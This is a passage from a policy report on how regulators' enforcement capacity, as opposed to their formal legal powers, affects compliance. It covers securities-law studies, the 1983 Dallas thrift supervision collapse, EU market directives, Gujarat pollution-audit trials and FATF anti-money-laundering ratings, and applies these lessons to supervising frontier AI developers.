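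Evidence also suggests that the text of the law matters. *Insider Trading Laws and Stock Markets Around the World* finds that countries with stricter insider-trading laws generally have more widely spread share ownership, more accurate prices and shares that are easier to trade. But strict laws may be more common in countries that enforce them, in which case enforcement would explain part of the correlation.

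### Formal powers against staff and budgets

In *What Works in Securities Laws?*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006) used the law itself to build a finer measure of enforcement than whether a country has had a first prosecution. They asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries to describe the rules for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, and turned the answers into three indices running from 0 to 1. The disclosure index covers what the company must reveal to buyers. The liability index covers how easily investors can recover losses caused by a misleading prospectus. The public enforcement index covers the regulator's independence, its power to make rules and to demand documents and testimony, the orders it can give, and the criminal penalties available.

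La Porta and colleagues compared the indices with seven measures of stock-market development, including the value of shares held by outsiders, the number of listed companies and the value of new listings. They controlled for income per head, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' rights in company law. Stronger disclosure rules were associated with a more developed market on all seven measures. Stronger public enforcement was associated with a more developed market on only two, and on none when all three indices were included in the same equation. They concluded that public enforcement played "a modest role at best" and was unlikely to help poor countries start a stock market, and the World Bank soon gave similar advice.

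The United States and Australia have the highest scores on the public enforcement index, at 0.90. The Philippines scores 0.83, Peru 0.78, Germany 0.22 and Japan 0. These scores may summarize the statutes fairly, but they give little information about how likely a fraudulent company was to be investigated in the Philippines or Japan.

In an October 2002 draft, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002) reported that public enforcement benefited markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies. By July 2003 they found "almost no evidence" that it did. Between the draft and the published article they changed the components of the index, the control variables and the list of outcomes. None of these changes was unreasonable, but in a sample of 49 countries they were enough to reverse the main finding.

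One result survived all the revisions. In the draft, public enforcement was associated with a more valuable stock market only in countries with efficient courts. In the article, it was associated with more valuable markets, more listed companies and more new listings in the richer half of the countries, but with none of these in the poorer half. Dividing countries by quality of government instead of income gave similar results. Comparing the halves is a rough way to estimate d, and the result is in the direction that the theory of state capacity predicts. The evidence is weak, because each half contains only about two dozen countries, and finding a clear result in one half and an unclear result in the other does not prove that the halves differ.

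Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, measured enforcement by the regulator's staff per million people and its budget relative to the size of the economy. They objected to measuring it by legal powers because many regulators who can refer cases to criminal prosecutors never do, and broad authority is of little use to an agency with a tiny budget. France scores 0.77 on the index of formal powers, well above average, but its securities regulator had a budget of $28,900 for each $1 billion of national income, about a third of the mean. The Netherlands had slightly below-average powers but well above-average resources. Canada had nearly 39 securities regulatory staff per million people, while Spain, with an economy of similar size, had just over eight.

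When Jackson and Roe added their measures to La Porta and colleagues' analysis, the result reversed. Staff or budget was statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests, and the index of formal powers in three of 12. With both kinds of measure in the same equation, resources were significant in seven of eight tests and formal powers in one. When tested against the disclosure and liability indices, resources did about as well as disclosure, while liability rules mostly had no effect or a negative one. These counts overstate the evidence, because every test uses much the same few dozen countries.

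La Porta and colleagues had tried a measure of staff and found nothing. They used the total number of employees, apparently without dividing by population, and a raw headcount mostly reflects the size of the country. A regulator with 400 staff would be large for a country of five million people and tiny for one of 200 million. Dividing by population isn't obviously right either, because Jackson and Roe found that larger economies spend proportionally less on their regulators. A big country may therefore police its market well with fewer staff per person. For frontier AI developers, dividing by population makes little sense, since the number of engineers needed to examine one company's models is about the same in Denmark as in Germany. Staff per supervised developer would be more informative.

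The dispute is partly about whether "public enforcement" means a regulator's legal powers, its resources, or how it uses both. Even indexes of formal powers can disagree. One that counts whether the law allows fines or prison for the people behind an improper deal between a company and its insiders has a correlation of −0.11 with La Porta and colleagues' index. Neither index has a correlation above 0.5 with staff or budgets. The choice of measure therefore determines whether a study tests legal authority or administrative capacity.

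Jackson and Roe considered measuring what regulators do through fines, cases and conviction rates, but decided against it. Many countries publish no such data, and a low number of cases can be a sign of successful deterrence. These figures also depend on national style. Britain and the United States devoted similar resources to securities regulation, but the United States imposed more formal sanctions and Britain relied more on supervision and private pressure. Japan also relies on informal guidance.

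Staff and budgets are also imperfect measures of enforcement. Relative to the size of the economy, Nigeria's securities regulator appeared to have four times the budget of its American counterpart and about ten times that of regulators in countries of similar wealth. Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point, corruption, or jobs with no duties. Leaving Nigeria out strengthened their results. But when they used statistical methods that limit the influence of extreme cases, resources remained significant in only 71% of tests with one method and 50% with another, compared with 54% and 63% for disclosure. Resources also did not predict how widely shares were held or how efficient and stable the market was, and had no strong effect on the cost of capital, which had responded to first prosecutions.

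The size of the main estimate is another reason to be cautious about treating it as causal. In the average country, listed companies were worth about 80% of national income. Where the regulator's annual budget was one standard deviation higher, or roughly $109,000 more for each $1 billion of national income, they were worth nearly twice that. If the larger budget caused the difference, $109,000 of extra spending would have added almost $800 million in share value. It is more plausible that larger markets lead to larger regulators.

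Jackson and Roe agree that causation between markets and regulators' budgets probably runs both ways, but they reject the idea that it runs only from markets to budgets. Some regulators are funded by fees and others by political appropriations, so budgets don't grow automatically with the market. Congress also cut the SEC's funding during the stock-market boom of the 1990s, then increased it after the energy company Enron collapsed. This pattern suggests that capacity grows more through political will, prompted by scandal, than through a steady assessment of need.

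### Studies of one regulator over time

Studying one agency over time avoids many of the differences between countries. Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, tracked the SEC from shortly after the Second World War until 2010. When its resources grew, it opened more investigations but brought fewer enforcement cases. They attribute the drop in cases to better compliance by companies. Judging by case counts alone, extra money would have seemed to weaken the agency. The decline could have other causes, such as a shift towards bigger, slower cases, but the rise in investigations makes it unlikely that the agency simply did less.

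*Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, a 2024 CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Howell Jackson and Jeffery Zhang, summarises their review of the later research. They concede that comparisons across many countries are poorly suited to showing causation. They rely instead on newer studies with better data, several of them on the SEC's cases and its allocation of resources, which in their view establish that enforcement changes markets. They also report that more intensive enforcement is significantly associated with market results in countries that put more resources into regulatory reform. Jackson's verdict on the evidence deserves some caution because he took part in the debate as co-author of Jackson and Roe. The causal evidence also comes largely from the United States, whose securities regulator is among the best-resourced in the world. It shows that enforcement matters there, but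 not whether a weak agency would get the same return on an extra million dollars.

Extending the review to cryptocurrencies produced no clear policy lesson. Standard yardsticks such as the cost of capital are poorly defined for digital assets, and a fall in price after a crackdown may mean either that regulators destroyed a useful business or that buyers no longer expect to profit from a fraud. AI safety rules are similarly hard to evaluate because they aim mainly to prevent rare, severe harm, for which there is no equivalent of a share price.

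### Powers and capacity in misinformation law

*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), the broadest recent comparison outside finance, covers 409 laws, drafts and policies from 1995 to 2025 on false and harmful information online. It scores the breadth and severity of each from 0 to 20, adding points for the subjects covered and the powers granted: one for ordering corrections, two for ordering removal, three for fines and five for imprisonment. Measures in Asia and the Pacific averaged 12.0 and those in Africa 10.3, compared with 6.5 in the group of western Europe and similar countries.

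The correlation between this score and the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness was −0.03, so the two shared less than 0.1% of their variation. The correlation with the rule of law was −0.26, so powers were slightly broader where legal institutions were weaker.

The −0.03 figure compares law with capacity, and it shows that a government's general competence is almost no guide to the powers in its statutes. A weak state can enact a prison sentence as easily as a strong one, as the idea of isomorphic mimicry predicts. The figure can't show whether capacity affects enforcement, because the calculation leaves out enforcement, the outcome in the equation. If powers and capacity vary separately, good data on enforcement would let researchers tell their effects apart.

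A high score also does not mean a better or more ambitious law. Abbas and colleagues found that, of the indicators they compared with the score of each jurisdiction's strongest measure, political freedom had the closest correlation (−0.35, across 132 jurisdictions), with less free countries tending to grant broader powers. Some of those laws let officials decide what is true and jail people who disagree. The scores may therefore partly reflect a wish to silence critics, which makes them a poor model for rules that require AI companies to test their products.

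Abbas and colleagues give one example of enforcement increasing under a largely unchanged law. South Korean police recorded about 16 arrests from 793 reported cases of sexual deepfakes over three years. In the first nine months of 2024, they apprehended 387 suspects and received 812 reports. The ratio of arrests to reports thus rose from about 2% to 48%, although parliament strengthened the law only in September of that year. The rise coincided with a dedicated police task force, but also with greater public attention, which may have brought in better evidence and more pressure to act. The figures therefore reflect the combined effect of capacity and willingness to act.

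### What country comparisons cannot separate

Rich countries have better-paid officials, older courts, more journalists and more experienced investors, and any of these could improve a market or make a rule effective. Researchers try to allow for this by holding income constant. But in La Porta and colleagues' data, income per head correlates at 0.75 with ratings of property rights, 0.88 with ratings of corruption and 0.89 with ratings of the rule of law. They report that their results stay much the same when any of these ratings replaces income, which supports their conclusions but makes it hard to tell whether wealth or good government is responsible.

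When two explanatory variables have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.88 the factor is about 4.4, so 49 countries provide about as much information on the separate effect of either variable as 11 countries would if the two were unrelated. Adding more controls usually makes this worse. The usual remedy is to find something that affected enforcement but could not have affected the market in any other way. La Porta and colleagues used the origin of each country's commercial law, which conquest or colonisation often fixed long before modern stock markets existed. This worked for the rules protecting investors, but Jackson and Roe found that it failed for regulators' resources. They used the size of the economy instead and got significant results in six of eight cases. They admit that it is a weak tool and that large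 economies may need large markets for other reasons.

Expert ratings of a country's institutions may rise with the country's success. If a booming stock market improves the reputation of a country's judges, a researcher will find that highly rated judges predict booming stock markets, even if the judges had no effect on the market. Staff numbers and budgets avoid this problem, which is a strong reason to prefer them despite their errors.

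Enforcement records are biased toward capable states, because it takes a competent administration to publish them. If a strong state and a weak state each bring ten cases, but outsiders can find nine from the strong state and three from the weak one, the strong state will seem to enforce its law three times as often. Missing records of this kind exaggerate the link between capacity and enforcement. Abbas and colleagues found their most detailed records in Singapore and at the European Commission, while the regions with the highest average powers had much less public reporting. Most of their searches were in English, and they could not establish the current status of 42 of the 409 measures.

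A general index would also miss a case like France, which has a strong central state but had a thinly funded securities regulator. Capacity does seem to spread between related fields. Jackson and Roe note that countries with well-resourced securities regulation also tend to supervise banks and insurers intensively. But those agencies share accountants, lawyers and decades of experience, and an AI office can borrow lawyers more easily than it can borrow people who know how to test a model.

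Jackson and Roe counted the staff and budgets of financial regulators across countries. No cross-country dataset on AI enforcement yet includes similar figures, and neither do the misinformation data. Abbas and colleagues want their mid-2027 update to include a measure of capacity, possibly covering specialist enforcement units, staff, funding and caseloads.

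## Natural and field experiments

Jackson and Roe found that countries with better-staffed securities regulators tend to have larger stock markets, but they could not tell how much of the difference the regulators caused. No government would agree to test this by removing a regulator's staff, leaving its rules unchanged and watching what companies do, but something very close to that happened in the American South in 1983. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one factor for some parties and not for others, almost as if by chance. In a field experiment, researchers make the change themselves and randomly choose whom it affects.

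### A regulator that lost its staff

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, are American lenders that take in household savings and lend most of the money out as home mortgages. In 1980 they held about half of all US mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them, under a board in Washington. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies the ninth district, which covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. The district's Federal Home Loan Bank moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983.

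The move had little to do with the health of the thrifts. Texas had wanted the office since the 1950s, the Arkansas delegation in Congress had kept it in Little Rock until its influence waned, and the official justification was largely Dallas's airport. The bank gave its employees a few months' notice and a poor relocation package, and 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Nearly all of the eleven who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. The two remaining field agents split the district along the Red River and had almost 500 thrifts between them. In the later years of the crisis that followed, supervisors normally handled at most three thrifts each.

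The departures left the ninth district with almost no officials who were allowed to use their judgement. Examiners, who worked for Washington, checked the thrifts' books against technical rules and had no authority to judge whether a loan was sound. Supervisors, who worked for the regional banks, could assess loans and managers and press a thrift's directors to change course. In the 2017 draft of their paper, Kandrac and Schlusche trace this split to lobbying by the thrifts' trade association, which blamed examiners' discretion for many closures in the Great Depression.

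Examinations per thrift also fell by 28% in the year after the move, and visits that had normally taken several days often lasted less than a day. The bank's president had warned beforehand that supervisory skills were "not routinely available in any job market". A government drive to cut staff then slowed the hiring of replacements, and supervision stayed thin for about two years.

The rules, meanwhile, did not change. Federally chartered thrifts had the same capital requirements and limits on lending in every district, so Kandrac and Schlusche restricted their main analysis to them, about 170 in the ninth district. Congress had recently given these thrifts new ways to take risks. Laws of 1980 and 1982 let them lend much more for commercial property, land development and construction, which most of their managers knew little about and where borrowers defaulted more often than on home loans.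 Kandrac and Schlusche used the share of a thrift's assets in such investments as their main measure of risk, and estimated

effect of lost supervision = change in the ninth district − change elsewhere

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. Subtracting the change elsewhere removes anything that affected thrifts nationwide, such as interest rates. Comparing changes instead of levels removes lasting differences between districts. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the relocation, as they had in the year before.

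Between the move and June 1985, the risky share of assets rose on average by 5.0 percentage points more in the ninth district than elsewhere, or by 3.3 points after allowing for differences in local economies and in the thrifts' own finances. The gap widened to more than seven points by the end of 1985. Before the move, risky investments had made up about 10% of the district's thrift assets. The district's thrifts also added 15–21% more to their total assets than thrifts elsewhere.

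Their published accounts gave no warning. Capital is the owners' money that absorbs a lender's losses, and the ninth district's thrifts reported capital ratios 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher than the comparison would predict. The whole gain came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which counted towards the official ratio but did little to protect depositors. Without those items the ratio was about one point lower, a serious fall for thrifts whose net worth averaged roughly 4% of assets. This was a form of mock compliance, and an official who read only the filings would have thought the thrifts had become safer.

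To work out how many thrifts failed as a result, Kandrac and Schlusche estimated how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in the other eleven districts between 1983 and 1990. They then applied those estimates to the extra risk in the ninth district. The extra risk raised the odds of failure by an estimated 30%, or about five more failures per hundred thrifts, compared with 26 per hundred elsewhere. They attribute roughly 24 additional failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the collapse of supervision, and describe the calculation as naive. Five per cent of 170 thrifts is only eight or nine, so they seem to have reached 24 by assuming that all of the district's nearly 500 thrifts reacted alike, including state-chartered ones that the main analysis left out.

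Failures in the Dallas district also cost the government's insurance fund more. Its losses, as a share of the failed thrift's assets, were 30–48 percentage points higher than in failures elsewhere. One reason was that more of the loans were bad, so the buyers of failed thrifts took over less. Another was delay. A year before failing, the district's thrifts had two to three times the odds of already being below the legal minimum of 3% net worth. Where there were too few officials to act, even a clear breach of a numerical rule went without consequence for longer.

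Oil is the obvious alternative explanation, since the ninth district included Texas and Louisiana. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore compared Arkansas, where oil accounted for less than 2% of the economy, with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Arkansas thrifts still increased their risky lending by about five points more than Missouri thrifts. Texas thrifts behaved no worse than others in the ninth district. The most persuasive evidence comes from commercial banks in the same district, which were similar in size and business but had different supervisors. A local property boom should have encouraged them to take more risk too, but they showed no significant rise in risky lending, and their failures cost no more than usual.

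Some doubt remains because only one district out of twelve lost its supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche treated each county as a separate piece of evidence when calculating their margins of error, so the estimates are probably less precise than they look. The estimates also measure the loss of almost all supervision. The effect of cutting a regulator's staff by a tenth could be much smaller than a tenth of that effect, or larger.

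At the start of 1986 the chairman of the Washington board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from the other eleven districts for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, and many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% over the previous year, and staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The risky share of thrifts' assets stopped rising relative to other districts once the visiting staff arrived, although they had no prior knowledge of the thrifts. The halt is weaker evidence than the earlier rise, because oil prices collapsed in early 1986 and would have cooled property lending in Texas anyway. The visiting staff also came too late to prevent loans that the thrifts had already made.

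### The same rules in 26 countries

Unlike the ninth district, where supervision changed while the rules stayed the same, the European Union later introduced identical new rules in countries with very different regulators. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, a working paper by Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2011, revised 2016), studied two directives, EU laws that each member state must write into its own national law. The Market Abuse Directive of 2003 dealt with insider trading and market manipulation, and the Transparency Directive of 2004 with companies' financial reports. Most countries already had rules on both subjects. The directives mainly added supervision by requiring each country to make an authority responsible for monitoring compliance and give it the power to investigate. In Sweden, for example, the stock exchanges reviewed annual reports themselves until the state's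 financial supervisor took over in July 2007.

Countries brought the directives into force at different times, which makes it possible to compare them. The Market Abuse Directive took effect in Lithuania in April 2004 but in Luxembourg only in May 2006. The Transparency Directive took effect in Germany and Britain in January 2007 but in the Czech Republic only in August 2009. Germany adopted the Market Abuse Directive nine months before France, so during those months French companies indicate how German ones might have fared without it. The method would fail if governments had timed their laws to coincide with changes in the market. But in the five large countries whose timetables Christensen and colleagues traced, eight to 22 months passed between the first published draft and the law taking effect, so a government would have had to forecast its stock market that far ahead.

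Christensen and colleagues measured liquidity, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a share without moving its price. Fear of insiders reduces liquidity because dealers who may be buying from someone better informed protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. The study combined that gap with how far prices moved per dollar traded, how often a share's price did not move, and an estimate of total trading costs. The data covered 4,846 companies in 24 EU countries, Iceland and Norway from 2001 to mid-2011.

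Liquidity improved by about 11% after the Market Abuse Directive and 9% after the Transparency Directive. Each directive saved investors in the average company between $130,000 and $430,000 a year in trading costs. Liquidity showed no sign of improving in the year before either law took effect. Christensen and colleagues also assigned random dates to the directives in an earlier period, and none of 500 attempts produced an effect as large as the real one. In Germany, Ireland and Britain, they compared companies on regulated exchanges with similar companies on markets that the directives largely left alone, and liquidity improved 7–9% more for the regulated companies.

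The gains appeared before regulators had taken their first enforcement action under the new rules, whereas in Bhattacharya and Daouk's data the benefit came only with the first prosecution. The content of the laws may explain the difference. Many of the insider-trading laws in their data created an offence without providing for its enforcement, while the directives required a named authority with investigative powers, which investors could see from the start.

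### Hysteresis

Countries differed widely around this average. Before looking at the data, Christensen and colleagues set out two possibilities. If weak countries mainly lacked good rules, the directives should have helped them most, and Europe's markets should have become more alike. If some deeper obstacle had made the old rules ineffective, it would persist under the new ones, and countries with a good record would gain most. They call the second pattern hysteresis, a term from physics for materials whose present state depends on their past.

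Christensen and colleagues measured past regulation using the World Bank's 2003 ratings of regulatory quality and split the countries at the OECD median. Liquidity in countries above the median improved by about 21% after the Market Abuse Directive and 17% after the Transparency Directive, but it did not improve in countries below the median. They then divided each group by how fast the securities regulator's staff had grown between 2004 and 2009, relative to the number of listed companies.

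| Past regulation | Growth in regulator's staff | Countries | Gain from Market Abuse Directive | Gain from Transparency Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Above median | 7 | 27% | 24% |
| Strong | Below median | 4 | 9% | 2%* |
| Weak | Above median | 8 | −7%* | −10% |
| Weak | Below median | 7 | 6%* | 1%* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 10% level.

Among countries with strong past regulation, those that hired more staff gained far more. Among the others, hiring made no clear difference, and the one result that might not be due to chance was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Christensen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced staff growth with the maximum fine, the regulator's legal powers, or evidence that enforcement had actually increased. In each case, countries that were strong on both that measure and past regulation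 gained most, and those with weak past regulation gained almost nothing.

This suggests that common rules may not make countries converge. Suppose trading a share costs 1% of its value in one country and 3% in another, and both adopt the same directive. If costs fall by a fifth in the first country and don't change in the second, trading in the second goes from three times as expensive to almost four times. The gap grows even though both governments did what the EU asked. The EU's AI Act could have similarly uneven effects, since it also relies in part on national authorities.

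The staggered dates are good evidence that the directives caused the average improvement. They do not show why some countries gained more than others, as Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, because countries with strong past regulation also differ in other ways. The groups in the table are small, which makes the detailed figures less reliable. Staff growth is also an imperfect sign of capacity, since a tiny agency that doubles its staff is still very small.

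The label "weak" may also be misleading. The World Bank's rating concerns policies that "permit and promote private sector development", and by that standard France and Norway fell below the line while Estonia was above it. Few people would call Norway's state incapable. The split may partly reflect how friendly a country was to investors, whose trading determines liquidity. However, Christensen and colleagues got similar results when they instead used ratings of the rule of law, auditing standards or the powers of securities regulators.

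They suggest several obstacles that might persist from one rule to the next, including scarce resources, slow bureaucracies, political pressure and industry influence over the regulator. Another could be that investors have stopped expecting enforcement. If that is the main obstacle, a few years of visible enforcement could overcome it. If the main obstacle is the bureaucracy or the courts, reforming one agency will not be enough. The study measured benefits but not the costs of compliance and supervision, so the directives may have been a net loss in some countries with weak past regulation.

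### Two trials with a pollution regulator

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has strict pollution limits but also three of the country's five most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which enforces the limits at about 20,000 plants, has coercive capacity. In the year before the trials, it cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants in the auditing trial. Weak enforcement there was more likely to come from poor information or too few inspections, and the Board let a team of economists test both explanations.

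*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which economists and Gujarat's pollution control board doubled the rate of inspections at a group of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. Although enforcement activity at those plants doubled, compliance rose only slightly, and the air and water were little better.

They favour the explanation that the random visits were poorly targeted. When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest, whereas random visits went to clean and dirty plants alike. Under the Board's own choices, half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst suspects might receive ten. The Board also reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so a visit that found a small excess had few consequences.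 If one plant in ten is a gross polluter, a random inspector finds one on 10% of visits, while an official whose suspicions are right 30% of the time finds three times as many.

Duflo and colleagues used the trial's results to model how the Board and the plants behaved. In their simulations, inspections that the Board chose for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio depends on the model's assumptions and is not a direct result of the trial. The Board knew enough to choose better than at random, but its information about pollution was still poor. They found that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

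The other trial aimed to improve that information. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an independent environmental auditor, who visited three times a year and took samples. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The rules included safeguards such as certification every two years, a limit of 15 plants per audit team and the threat of disqualification for false reports. But control plants in the trial paid an average of 24,000 rupees (somewhat under $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

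*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, a random half of which came under a new auditing system. For each of those plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

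Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they would attract no attention. Under the new system, the share was 23 percentage points lower, a drop of about 80%. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked for plants in both groups at the same time. They reported more truthfully where the new system applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

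The plants also polluted less. In a separate survey of 408 of them about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most. This fits the Board's habit of reserving harsh penalties for the worst offenders, who had the most to lose from a truthful report. The Board could already shut plants down, and more reliable reports made it more likely to shut down the right ones.

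Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable however often someone checks the readings. If the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, a randomly assigned auditor will skip the sampling too. If no one checks the readings, an auditor paid a higher fee can keep the money and still take a bribe. This argument is plausible, but the only separate evidence concerns the accuracy bonus, and it comes from comparing auditors over time, not from random assignment.

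The design had other limits. Roughly three plants in ten submitted no audit report in a given year under either system, and better auditors had no effect on plants that ignored the duty. Plants knew the dates of audit visits in advance and could clean up for the day. The research project paid for the central fund, and a permanent scheme would need another source of money, such as a levy on the plants. Still, the results persuaded the Board to start changing its regulations to make audits independent, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the trial.

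### How far the results apply to AI

All of these studies hold the written rule constant or give everyone the same one, so the differences they found must come from how governments applied it. The evidence on thrifts and factories is strong enough to conclude that administrative capacity causes compliance. It is harder to explain why extra capacity worked so quickly in one place and so poorly in another. In Dallas, 250 borrowed officials seem to have stopped the growth of risky lending almost at once, while in Gujarat doubling inspections barely reduced pollution, and in half of Europe additional staff made no visible difference to the markets.

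The examiners sent to Dallas were already trained, had the same legal powers as at home, and went to thrifts that nobody had properly examined for two years. A working system of sanctions also backed them. An agency that adds staff without these advantages strengthens one step of enforcement while another still fails. For AI, the hardest of these advantages to reproduce is the supply of trained people. The Washington board could borrow examiners from eleven other districts that examined the same kind of lender under the same rules. A government that suddenly needed 250 people able to examine a frontier model would have few other regulators to borrow them from.

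Researchers could not easily repeat these studies on frontier developers either, because there are so few of them. As a rule of thumb, a trial with one measurement per company needs about 16/d² companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. Detecting the effect of 0.21 standard deviations found in Gujarat would take about 360 plants per group with one reading each. The trial managed with fewer partly because it took around seven readings at each plant. With five developers in each group, the effect would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations, more than eight times as large. Developers also watch one another closely, so treating one differently would probably change how the others behave. Companies that use AI to screen job or loan applications are better subjects, because there are many of them. A regulator could randomly assign several hundred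 of them to one of two inspection methods and learn something within a year or two.

The studies also had measurable outcomes. Thrifts filed figures on their property loans, exchanges recorded prices every day, and a laboratory could measure what came out of a factory's pipe. Thrift failures took years to occur, but there were hundreds by 1990. Researchers studying AI safety rules would have to count something more frequent than the disasters the rules aim to prevent, such as whether a developer ran the tests it had promised or delayed a release after a bad result. These measures are useful, but they could become unreliable if nobody checks the information behind them, as thrifts' reported capital did.

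The researchers in Gujarat could check auditors' reports because everyone agreed on how to measure pollution. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, at the same outlets, so a large gap between the two readings was good evidence of a false report, and the researchers could pay auditors for accuracy. Tests for dangerous abilities in an AI model are less settled. Two honest teams may get different results because one wrote better prompts or had more time, or because the developer updated the model between their visits. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could then reward auditors for using the same weak test.

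However, the auditing trial's lesson about who pays the auditor does not depend on such precision. A company that chooses its own auditor and can drop one that reports bad news gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, whether the company makes dye or software. Outside evaluators already test some AI models by agreement with the developers. A regulator with few engineers could assign those evaluators, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat a sample of their tests. It would still need enough technical capacity to recognise a poor test, but that takes fewer people than running every test itself.

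## Enforcement records in finance

Supervisors' own records cover many more countries than an experiment can. The broadest concern money laundering, the passing off of criminal proceeds as lawful income. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets the international standards against it. These require governments to make banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments, and to prosecute launderers and confiscate their money. According to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026), 205 jurisdictions have committed to these standards. FATF and its nine regional bodies send experts from other governments to assess how far each jurisdiction complies with them.

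### One score for laws, another for results

The experts grade each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance covers 40 recommendations on the laws, powers and agencies that FATF requires. Effectiveness covers 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators pursue money laundering and courts punish it. Both scales have four grades, and the top two count as a pass. A country can therefore pass on a recommendation because it has made money laundering a crime, but fail on an outcome because its prosecutors rarely bring a case.

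FATF (2022) took stock of the first 120 evaluations to use this double score:

| Countries | Pass rate on laws | Pass rate on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

FATF's members are mostly large economies with important banks. They lead other countries by 12 percentage points on laws and 29 on effectiveness, as one would expect if applying a law takes much more capacity than passing it. But the comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from that of wealth, or from that of a financial centre's stronger interest in its reputation.

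The gap between rules and enforcement is widest where officials have to check whether a company's paperwork is true. About 52% of the countries had adequate rules on beneficial ownership (the real people behind a company), but only 9% applied them effectively. Only 10% supervised banks and other regulated businesses effectively. Large international banks generally understood their risks, while estate agents, lawyers and accountants mostly did not. Many governments also assessed their risks late, which left little time to act on them before the experts' visit. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest national assessment of money-laundering risks within a year of the visit, and for more than half it was their first.

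Part of the gap arises because FATF can raise a country's technical grades between full evaluations if the country submits new laws, but leaves its effectiveness grades unchanged until the next full evaluation. The 76% technical figure includes these upgrades, and the 21% effectiveness figure has no equivalent. For the recommendation on assessing risk, upgrades raised the pass rate from just over 50% to 75%.

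The newest results avoid this problem because both sets of grades for each country come from the same visit. By 26 May 2026, FATF (2026) had published grades for seven countries under its revised method. The countries received passing grades on 261 of 280 technical ratings (93%) and 43 of 77 effectiveness ratings (56%).

| Country | Technical passes (of 40) | Effectiveness passes (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
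| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Austria and Latvia score equally well on their laws but have very different results, and Malaysia has a perfect legal score but passes on barely half the outcomes. General state capacity does not explain the ranking either, since Austria and Belgium are richer than Serbia and have long-established civil services. Latvia's case suggests that a government can build capacity in one field within a few years. eucrim's *MONEYVAL Sixth Round Mutual Evaluation Report on Latvia* records substantial progress since the previous evaluation in 2018.

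Seven countries are too few for firm conclusions, and different teams graded them. MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's regional body, evaluated Latvia and Serbia, and it may be more lenient than the teams that examined Austria and Belgium. Effectiveness grades are also expert judgements rather than counts of cases, so they share some weaknesses with the ratings behind the general indexes.

When rich states fall short, the cause is often something other than a lack of capacity. FATF has also reviewed its members' rules for gatekeepers, the professionals such as lawyers and accountants who can help criminals hide money. Over half of the members scored above 80%, but seven scored below 50%, and those seven produce more than half of the world's economic output, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF publishes horizontal review of gatekeepers technical compliance related to corruption*. Governments of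 that size could certainly draft the missing rules, so their failure to do so looks like a lack of political will, perhaps because these professions are well organised and dislike being regulated. Canada has a different weakness, and in September 2026 FATF told it to strengthen the investigation and prosecution of sophisticated money laundering, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada should strengthen prosecution of sophisticated financial crime, global watchdog says* (2026).

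### The grey list

FATF's main sanction is publicity. It cannot fine a country, but it publishes a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", commonly called the grey list. A listed government agrees to an action plan and reports on its progress. FATF also keeps a shorter black list, which in October 2026 contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, and calls on other countries to take tougher measures against those on it.

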